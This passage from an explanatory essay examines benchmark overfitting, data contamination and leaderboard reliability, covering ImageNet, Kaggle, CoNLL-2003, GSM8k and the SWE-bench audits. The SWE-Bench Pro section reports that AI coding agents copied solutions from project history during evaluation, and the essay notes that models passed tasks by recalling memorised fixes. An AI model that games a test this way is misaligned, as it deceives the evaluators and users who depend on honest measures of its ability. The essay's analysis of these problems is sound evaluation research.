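where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. Take σ = 1 and two classifiers with skills of 2 and 1.5. If the average difficulty μ is 0, they score 92% and 86%. If it rises to 0.5, they score 86% and 76%. Both scores fall, the order stays the same, and the gap widens from under 7 points to almost 10. A slope above 1 can therefore come from harder items, and it could hide a small amount of overfitting.

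Harder items explain the drop, but not why years of reuse did so little damage. Mania and colleagues suggest the reason is that the models are so similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. This similarity leaves less room for a lucky winner, as it does among entrants in a competition. An agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which reduces the chance differences between models by more than a third.

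When Mania and colleagues included this similarity in their calculation, the number of models that could be reliably evaluated on ImageNet rose about fourfold, to roughly a million. That calculation applies to models fixed in advance, though, and covering models chosen in response to earlier test results requires stronger assumptions. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may also help, since *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through test reuse is harder with many classes.

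### Hidden test sets on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because they usually split one test set at random into a public and a private part. Teams see their public scores throughout the competition, and private scores determine the winner. If public scores are clearly higher than private ones, harder private items can't be the reason.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) analysed 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, public and private scores rose together and stayed close. The exception did not have a random split. The largest competition had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test items, and even its top submissions showed little sign of overfitting.

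Other competitions showed slight signs of overfitting. In one on predicting insurance purchases, the top tenth of submissions scored about one point higher on the public part of the test set than on the private part. In several competitions, the differences between public and private scores were larger than a simple chance model would predict, especially for the top submissions and least for each team's first attempt. Mild adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. However, the chance model treats submissions as independent, and many of them probably came from the same standard software.

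Roelofs and colleagues set aside five competitions with large gaps. One was the competition without a random split, three had very small test sets, and one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Excluding the faulty split is clearly right. But in theory, small test sets should show the most overfitting, so the reassuring result applies mainly to large ones. The researchers suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, and many language benchmarks are much smaller, such as MATH-500, which has 500 problems.

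Kaggle teams also know that the private score decides the winner, which gives them a reason not to tune their models to the public one. Researchers working on an ordinary benchmark have no such incentive, and they may use the same test items for decades.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, is more pessimistic and concludes that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. But part of its evidence comes from the competitions with the largest average gaps. That part shows that large gaps exist, not how common they are. For comparison, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* examined automated searches in which software tries many settings and keeps the one with the best validation score. In about 60% of the searches, this did not hurt performance on separate test data.

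### Named entity recognition in 2020

Researchers have used the CoNLL-2003 test set for more than 20 years, and its top scores have stayed near 94%. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) built a new test set of almost the same length from Reuters stories published from 5 to 7 December 2020. To check that their labelling followed the original style, they also relabelled old stories without using the existing labels, and matched those labels with an F1 of 95.5%.

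They then trained more than 20 taggers on the original training data, five times each, and compared the scores on the old and new stories. The changes below are percentages of the old score. The years show when the text used for pretraining ends or, where that is unknown, when it was published.

| Tagger | Pretraining text | Change in F1 | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | to 2014 | −20.25% | −7 |
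| Flair | to 2014 | −5.57% | −7 |
| BERT (large) | to 2018 | −2.01% | +3 |
| T5 (large) | to 2019 | −0.59% | +11 |
| LUKE | to 2019 | +1.10% | 0 |

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 2.7 points on the new one. Liu and Ritter take this as evidence that the field did not overfit. The ratio alone doesn't prove it, because the newer taggers were also trained on more recent text, which would help them with news from 2020 even if they had overfitted the stories from 1996.

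A separate experiment gives better evidence for the effect of time. Liu and Ritter retrained the language model behind the ELMo tagger on news from 2016 to 2019 without changing its design. The tagger's F1 on the 2020 stories rose from 87.1% to 90.8%, while its score on the old test fell by only 0.3 points. The age of the text therefore accounted for most of ELMo's drop of about 5 points.

Liu and Ritter also mixed the original articles, split them again at random, and retrained the taggers. Nearly all the taggers scored higher on the new split than on the old one, the opposite of what we would expect from overfitting. But the new split was probably easier because it removed the time gap between the original training stories, from August 1996, and the test stories, from December. Liu and Ritter could run only one such split and acknowledge that it may have been an easy one.

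LUKE's result is the most relevant to the plateau. LUKE was among the best taggers on the old test and scored about a point higher on the new one, so its high score does not depend on the old stories. Wrong labels had lowered its old score, which rose by 2.7 points when Rueda and colleagues corrected them. If the labels on the 2020 stories are cleaner than the originals, the comparison could hide a small amount of overfitting. Overfitting still can't be the main reason scores stopped rising near 94%.

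### When the test is in the training data

In all these studies, researchers knew what data the classifiers and taggers had learned from, because the benchmark came with its own training set. Large language models learn from huge collections of web pages, which may contain test questions and their answers. This problem is called contamination. Unlike adaptive overfitting, where people adjust a model in response to its test scores, contamination exposes the model to the test items themselves during training.

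In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for contamination in GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems from 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, then tested models on both sets between April and July 2024.

The comparison works only if the new problems are as difficult as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, and ran three further checks:

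- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two models trained only on data from before 2021 did about equally well on both sets.

These checks would catch a large difference in difficulty but could miss a small one. Fourteen people are too few to measure a difference of a few per cent, and the two old models were very weak at mathematics.

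Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. A score of 80% on 1,205 problems has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, and the old score has its own margin. A 2-point drop could therefore be chance, but an 8-point drop is too large to be. Most of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new set. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both sets, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new one.

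This pattern is quite different from the one on ImageNet, where every model lost 11 to 14 points. If the new mathematics problems had simply been harder, the strong models should have dropped too, at least a little. The losses were concentrated in particular model families, which suggests that their training had something to do with it. (Models close to 100% had little room to show a benefit from memorisation, so their stable scores don't prove that their training data was clean.)

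Zhang and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8k test problems. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high probability and hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data.

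So contamination is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on problems that closely resembled those in GSM8k, or used GSM8k scores to choose between versions of a model, which would be adaptive overfitting. Even the affected models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

The different kinds of evidence point to different causes:

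| Observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All models drop by similar amounts on new items and keep their order | Harder or different items |
| Scores are higher on the public part of a random split than on the hidden part | Adaptive overfitting, or contamination if only the public part leaked |
| Gains on the old test bring little or no gain on new items | Adaptive overfitting |
| Some model families drop sharply and equally good ones don't | Contamination or training on very similar items |
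| A model assigns unusually high probability to the exact text of test items | Contamination |

None of these observations is conclusive alone. The passage of time is also a complication for language models, as it was for the CoNLL taggers, because new questions may involve facts or styles missing from older training data.

Another check is to change the test set's answers instead of its questions. The 2026 study of word sense disambiguation used corrected labels, which made memorisation an unlikely explanation for the models' gains. We can't generalise that result to other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, where contamination was a problem. Keeping test items secret should help in principle, but Akhtar and colleagues had too few private benchmarks to detect a benefit.

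*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that tests of generative AI should be modeled on competitions. Its authors were "deeply surprised" by how little harm the reuse of older test sets had done. This offers only limited reassurance about language models, because researchers controlled the training data for those older benchmarks.

### Can rankings outlast scores?

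Statisticians traditionally advise locking the test set away, but machine-learning researchers shared theirs freely and still made progress. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), Moritz Hardt, who co-invented the Ladder, investigates why benchmarks worked despite years of misuse. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

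Hardt argues that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models rather than its measurement of how good each one is. In the ImageNet replication, for example, PNASNet's accuracy fell from about 83% on the original test set to 72% on a new one, but it still beat ResNet-152. Anyone who had used the original benchmark to choose between the two would have chosen correctly, even though both models scored about 11 points lower on the new images.

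This view also changes how organisers should spend their money. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which describes work by Hardt's group, it is best to collect only one label per item when annotators are unreliable. An organiser who can pay for 3,000 labels could have three people label each of 1,000 items, or one person label each of 3,000. The second option leaves more wrong labels, so each system's score is less accurate. But random errors affect all systems in much the same way, and the extra items make it easier to tell the systems apart. The advice is riskier if annotators share systematic habits that some systems have learned, as happened in CoNLL-2003.

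Rankings are not always stable either. On the 2020 news stories, T5 rose 11 places and Flair fell seven, even though all the taggers had trained on the same labelled data. The taggers differed in design and in the age and amount of their pretraining text. ImageNet models were much more alike, and most had trained on the same photographs. A ranking therefore probably carries over best to new data when the models have had similar training.

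Language models rarely meet that condition. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems warns, in its presentation of Hardt's book, that evaluators don't know what web data a model was trained on, and that training on data resembling the test can distort the ranking as well as the scores. For example, two models might both score 70% without special preparation. If one of them has been trained on thousands of similar questions, it might score 78% and look clearly better, even if no test items leaked.

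Removing copies of the test questions from the training data would not fix this. Evaluators could instead give every model the same practice material before the test, which should reduce the advantage of models that had already practised. But the scores would then measure how well a model does after practice, and someone who wants to use the model as it is may care more about its score without the practice.

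Another option is a dynamic benchmark, in which people keep adding items that the current models get wrong, so that the test gets harder as the models improve. But Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

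## Why did two leading coding benchmarks stop ranking models?

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on one of the most widely used tests of AI coding, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation for reasons given in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best systems were statistically tied on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro still spread models widely, but about 30% of its tasks had faults, so it was unclear what the differences in their scores measured.

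### How hidden tests grade a code change

Both benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real software projects. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, a written report of a bug or a missing feature, which the project's developers later resolved. Grading works as follows:

1. The system gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix.
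2. It changes the code without seeing the tests.
3. A program applies the change and runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set already passed, and should still pass if the change has broken nothing else.
4. The system solves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

The benchmark runs tests on the system's change instead of comparing it with the developers' own solution, the reference fix, so any change that behaves correctly should pass. But the developers wrote the tests to check their own fix. The tests can therefore introduce label noise, either by being too strict and rejecting a good change or by being too weak and accepting a bad one.

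Many of the original tasks had unfair tests or vague descriptions. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes it as one of the best public tests of its kind, but limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

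The record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 tasks, in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Earlier progress had been much faster. To find out whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

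They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the reference fix that a good solution didn't need. In one task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions. A change that solves the problem under any other function name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description left out. One fix to the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
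- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

About 82 tasks are flawed (59.4% of the 138 audited). If no correct change could pass them, a perfect system would solve the other 418 tasks and score 83.6%. With the record at 80.9%, this noise ceiling seemed to leave less than three points to gain. The estimate is reasonable for overly strict tests, since o3 had consistently solved the 362 tasks outside the audit, which shows that a working change can pass their tests. But the audit covered only failures, so it couldn't find tests weak enough to let incorrect changes pass.

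Models soon went well past 84%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By June, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 95.0%, according to a table of developers' results in R&D World (2026). A score of 95.5% means passing about 477 of the 500 tasks. Even if Mythos 5 solved all 418 tasks without known flaws, it would still have had to pass about 60 of the 82 flawed ones to reach that score.

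Weaker systems had already passed some of the flawed tasks too. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the top ten entries on the public leaderboard together solve 91% of the tasks, although none solves more than about 80% alone. Between them, these ten systems have therefore solved at least 37 of the flawed tasks.

So 84% was not a hard limit. OpenAI's reviewers had described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", but most were evidently possible. A model can pass a test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention by guessing the name from the surrounding code's conventions or by remembering the reference fix.

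### Can models remember the fixes?

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included this parameter and the Django version that introduced it. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark, but either way it had information about the hidden tests that the task description didn't provide.

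OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, over 15 turns each. GPT-5, which had the reference fix and the tests, tried to get each model to reveal details it hadn't been given. A judge model rated the answers, and a second check excluded cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models could reproduce a reference fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a description and a fix from little more than the task's ID number.

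This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recite, so we can't tell from the experiment how many points contamination added to any score.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) cites evidence that contamination extends beyond a few fixes that models recite from memory. Given only the text of an issue, models named the file containing the bug 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% of the time on projects they had not seen. Liu and colleagues found no clear evidence that the top ten systems did better on older tasks, which have been public for longer. This is weak evidence against contamination, because even the newest tasks were public by 2023, before developers trained most of the leading models.

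The strongest argument that memorisation does not explain the high scores comes from Anthropic, which screened Claude Mythos Preview's results for memorised fixes. An AI auditor compared each change with the reference fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the fix. A simpler check searched for copied comments. If any attempt by any model looked suspicious, the researchers removed that task for all models. At the main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on the full SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points.

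Most of the lead therefore remained, and Anthropic reports similar gains on private benchmarks. But the screen mainly checks for copied code and comments. A model that remembers only the name "edit_only" can write the rest of the change itself, leaving little evidence for the auditor to detect. Anthropic also acknowledges that its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. The model is probably much better at coding than its predecessor, but its score still can't be taken as the share of issues it would fix in an unfamiliar project.

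### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and more realistic, with larger code changes and several programming languages. Its tasks come from public projects and start-ups' private code. At launch, the best models solved only about 23% of the public tasks, though they already solved more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's February tests had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix.

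The record on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the tasks themselves, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

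Nobody reviewed a control sample of the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher. It could also be somewhat lower, because the engineers reviewed only suspicious tasks and could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own view.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, 80.3% looks impossible. Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tasks with weak tests, which make a high score easier to get. The engineers most often named weak tests as the problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Moving those tasks back to the passable side changes the ceiling:

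| | AI-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if nobody can pass a broken task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken mainly because of weak tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Ceiling if those tasks are passable | about 77% | about 75% |

A score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, about 26 to 36 more than the two corrected ceilings allow. The model must have passed those extra tasks despite an overly strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading description. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the project OpenLibrary, where the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two. A model can pass only by ignoring the description, perhaps because it remembers the original code or copies the style of nearby code.

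In mid-June the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because models had copied solutions from the project's history instead of solving the tasks, The Decoder reports. This is cheating during the test rather than contamination, and test administrators can prevent it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group deletes all history after the issue and blocks internet access when it runs that benchmark.

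OpenAI had a commercial reason to find fault with SWE-Bench Pro, since its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% in the June table, far behind the 80.3% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But others had reached similar conclusions. Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat, although Datacurve also had an interest, since it publishes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

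### Tests that accept bad changes

OpenAI's first audit started from tasks that a model had failed, so it mostly found tests that were too strict. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead took 11,041 code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified, from the top 30 leaderboard entries, and ran them against stronger tests.

A language model wrote the stronger tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for parts of the relevant code that the original tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately wrong fixes that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 changes, or 19.8%. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

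The researchers read 100 of the rejected changes and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. They also checked the new tests by hand. The tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied too closely to the reference fix, so the researchers corrected them before computing these results.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, developers wanted to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The reference fix also converts the password to text, in case someone has entered it as a number. The original test used only a text password, so 25 changes without the conversion passed, and the new test rejects them. Omitting the conversion can cause a bug, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. A developer could therefore say that the new test checks for an unstated requirement, which is the fault OpenAI found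 in the SymPy task. The 19.8% is best read as an estimate that depends on how much a fix should do beyond what the issue asks.

SWE-Bench Pro had harder tasks but the same weakness in its tests. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Why the leaderboard can't order its top entries

The top entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard would be hard to rank even with perfect tests, because their results are so similar. The first two both solve 396 of the 500 tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, the top ten all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so only the other 164 can distinguish any of them.

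Dong and colleagues found that the top ten entries form a single tier. First and tenth place are 3.6 points apart, and neighbouring entries differ by at most 1.4 points. A true difference would have to be about 6.3 points for the study's test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Neighbours typically differ by one or two tasks. Under McNemar's test, a lead of fewer than six tasks can't be significant at the 5% level, because even when the leader solves five tasks that the other model fails, and fails none that the other solves, p = 0.06.

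The same benchmark had worked well two years earlier. In September 2024, its top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Dong and colleagues also applied their method to ten real entries about 5.7 points apart and got ten tiers, so the method can separate systems when their scores differ enough.

The exact number of tiers is less certain than the ties between neighbours. When Dong and colleagues resampled the tasks, the top ten split into two tiers 59% of the time. Liu and colleagues, who used a more lenient rule, put only the top eight in the first tier. But they found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top 30, and the smallest p-value was 0.545.

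Errors in the tests add to the problem. When Yu and colleagues applied stronger tests, 17.7% of the median entry's previously passing changes failed, with a range across entries of 10.8% to 23.2%. Dong and colleagues estimate that the true rates vary by about 2 points between entries, whereas the scores of neighbouring entries typically differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. About eight pairs also changed places when Dong and colleagues instead deleted the same share of passes at random, so the reversals are not evidence that the corrected order is the true one. The original order of neighbours was so close to chance that almost any change to the verdicts would reshuffle it. The correction did help to separate larger groups, reducing the number of top-30 entries in the first tier from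 23 to five.

Adding tasks of the same kind would help separate the top models, but very slowly. Liu and colleagues calculate that the benchmark would need about 26,000 tasks, 52 times as many as it has now, before the present difference between a typical pair of neighbours near the top became significant. Deleting the tasks that every model solves or fails widens the range of the top 30 from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but it doesn't make the differences more significant, because a paired test already ignores those tasks.

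The leaderboard also ranks combinations of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and controls how it works through a task, rather than models alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds and solves between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The teams differed in effort and experience as well as in software, so the scaffold may not explain the whole range. Still, the range is more than three times the spread among the top 30 entries. Fewer than half of all entries name their model in a usable form.

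Another arbitrary choice is how much each software project counts. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculated the scores with equal weight for each project instead of each task. In 31 of the 45 pairs in the top ten, the gap changed by at least 2 points, which is more than the gap between any two neighbours.

All these ties are between entries from 2025 or earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview, 13 points above its figure for Opus 4.6, or about 65 more tasks solved. That lead would be statistically significant even if the two models' results differed on about 126 tasks, the most their scores allow. Scores had therefore stagnated before the benchmark was saturated, since it could still register a large improvement. By June, though, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were half a point apart at about 95%, and each had fewer than 30 tasks left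 to solve.

### What pass/fail scoring leaves out

A benchmark can also stop ranking systems because it gives no credit for doing better than required. Dong and colleagues show this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests where the aim is to find the best possible solution. The official contest score separates the top ten of 145 models into three tiers. They then rescored the same runs as pass or fail, counting a run as a pass if it did at least as well as the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten fell into a single tier.

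Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, and pass/fail scoring gives a narrow win and a huge one the same score. Giving credit for the margin above the median brought back all three tiers. Partial credit for runs below the median didn't restore the ranking, because the top models were already above it.

The graded score they propose compares a run's result J with a weak baseline and a strong reference:

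score = log(J / J_baseline) / log(J_reference / J_baseline)

The baseline scores 0 and the reference 1. Anything below 0 counts as 0, anything above 3 counts as 3, and an invalid solution gets 0. Suppose the task is to speed up a program and the expert's version is four times as fast as the original:

| Speed compared with the original | Pass/fail | Credit capped at the expert | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
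| 2 times | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 times | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 times | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The logarithm makes successive improvements add up, so making a program four times faster and then four times faster again earns 1 + 1 = 2. The limit of 3 stops a single task from dominating the average. Without it, a task where the expert achieved only a 0.1% speedup would give enormous scores to anyone who did noticeably better.

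Raising the pass mark is a simpler remedy than using a graded score, but a graded score can separate both newer and older models. When Dong and colleagues required models to match the winner of each contest, the top ten newer models split into two tiers, but 89% of the older models scored zero on everything.

Graded credit helped much less on other benchmarks. The table shows how many tiers the top systems form under each method, where more tiers mean a finer ranking:

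| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Capped credit | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster code in real projects) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (Kaggle competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On SWE-fficiency and MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring still separated the leaders, so graded credit had no tie to break. On MLE-bench, graded credit made the ranking coarser because a few extreme results added noise. A fifth set of tasks, from the evaluation organisation METR, offered little to grade, since only 3.7% of runs beat the human reference. The evidence for graded credit therefore comes mainly from ALE-Bench, which already had a continuous score and showed a tie only after the researchers converted it to pass/fail.

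It also can't fix SWE-bench Verified, because most bug fixes have no quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues examined the tests for 30 of the benchmark's tasks and found none that compared a measurement, such as running time, with a threshold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, 18 of 89 tasks had such tests.

They reran 13 of those 18 with four models and recorded the measurements that the tests normally discard. Three of the models had the same number of passes. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, all runs by these three passed, but Claude Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. Each model ran each task only three times, so the results support differences on single tasks much better than they support a new overall ranking.

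### Would the developers accept the change?

Tests don't measure some qualities of a bug fix, such as whether other people can read and maintain the code. METR asked four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

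The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ in taste, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 points below the models' benchmark scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes into their projects.

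The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human fixes. The 95% interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rate in the example could be from 43% to 63%. METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty. The models also had just one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

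The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, some for breaking other code and some for not fixing the issue at all. The last group supports Yu and colleagues' finding that the tests accept wrong changes. METR found less evidence that the tests reject good changes. The maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found a good change that had been rejected on only one. OpenAI's audit seems to conflict with this result because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample included older models that also failed ordinary tasks.

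Through human review, METR also found a difference that the tests had missed: GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models'. The maintainers reviewed 60 passing changes by Claude Opus 4, 61 by GPT-5 and 63 by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the three models were almost level by the benchmark's standard.

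## Can a small gain still matter after scores have flattened?

A small gain can matter a great deal near the top of the scale, where one point may be half of the remaining errors. But someone has to show separately that the gain is real and that it is useful. A gain is statistically significant if chance is an unlikely explanation for it, and practically significant if it is large enough to matter to someone. Gains of about 0.1 points can be statistically significant on a very large test such as QQP even though no user would notice them, while a test with 500 items can be too small to detect a gain that would prevent thousands of mistakes at a company.

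### Halving the errors

Suppose a system's accuracy rises from 98% to 99%. In a hospital that processes a million records a year, that means 10,000 errors instead of 20,000. On a test set of 500 items, it means five errors instead of ten, a difference too small to be statistically significant even if the new system makes no new errors. On 2,000 items, errors would fall from 40 to 20, which is significant even if the two systems have no errors in common.

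Small gains also compound when a task has many steps. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and errors at different steps are independent, a system with 98% accuracy per step completes the task 67% of the time, and one with 99% completes it 82% of the time.

The percentage of errors removed can exaggerate a gain, though. Going from 99.98% to 99.99% also halves the errors, but it prevents only 100 mistakes per million. Wrong labels distort the percentage too. On CoNLL-2003, FLERT fell six points short of 100%, and about half of that gap came from wrong labels. A system that rose from 94.0% to 94.6% by fixing real mistakes would remove a tenth of the apparent errors but a fifth of the real ones. If it rose by matching more of the wrong labels, it would remove no real errors.

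### Evidence from several test sets

A gain too small to confirm on one test set may be clear across ten. The simplest way to check is the sign test, which uses only which system scores higher on each dataset. If two systems are equally good, the chance that the same one leads on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. Nine wins out of ten give a p-value of 0.02, and eight give 0.11.

The sign test ignores the size of each lead, which reduces its statistical power. Suppose one system is truly one point better on each of ten datasets, and the two systems disagree on 25 of the 500 items in each. The standard error of the gap on one dataset is then about one point, so a test on a single dataset would detect the gain only about 17% of the time. The sign test on all ten would detect it about half the time. Averaging the ten gaps reduces the standard error to 0.32 points, and a test on that average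 would detect the gain almost 90% of the time.

Both methods require the datasets to be independent. Ten variants of MMLU would be closer to one independent dataset than to ten. Luck in training can also make results on different datasets dependent, because a language model that happened to turn out well may be slightly ahead on all of them.

Selective reporting does even more damage. If researchers try 15 datasets and publish only the ten where their system won, readers will calculate a p-value of 0.002. Including the five losses raises it to 0.30.

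### Gains that did not add up

A field can report a long series of significant gains without improving overall. The best-known case comes from ad hoc retrieval, the task of finding relevant documents in a fixed collection for a new query. For *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected results from papers at two major conferences, SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008). The papers used test collections from TREC, a long-running series of shared tasks in document search. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, the same group reports that a great many papers had claimed significant improvements, but that there had been no overall gain on the TREC ad hoc collections.

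The explanation lies in the baselines, the systems researchers compared their own against. Suppose a carefully tuned older system scores 0.30. One team raises a poorly tuned baseline from 0.24 to 0.27, and another raises a different one from 0.25 to 0.28. Both gains may be real and statistically significant, but both new systems still score below the old one. Most researchers reported only their own experiments, so nobody noticed. Testing on more datasets wouldn't have helped either, since a system can beat a weak baseline on every dataset without beating the best older system.

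Two techniques may also fix the same weakness. If each adds three points to a poor system on its own, using both may add only three, and may add little or nothing to a good system that no longer has the weakness.

Lin (2018) complained that, despite earlier criticism, retrieval researchers still chose convenient systems to compare against, whereas papers in language processing usually repeated a table of the best earlier results. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) took up this complaint for neural search systems. It recalls two papers discussed in Lin's article whose results beat weak baselines but were no better than those of a well-tuned older keyword method.

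These doubts concerned classic retrieval tasks with few relevance labels and no data on user behaviour. A much larger benchmark, MS MARCO, later gave neural methods more training data and a public leaderboard. Its organisers report in *MS MARCO* (2021) that some of those methods reproduced their claimed improvements over traditional methods on the new benchmark. So the earlier comparisons were too weak to show which gains were real, but the field had not been wrong about neural networks in general.

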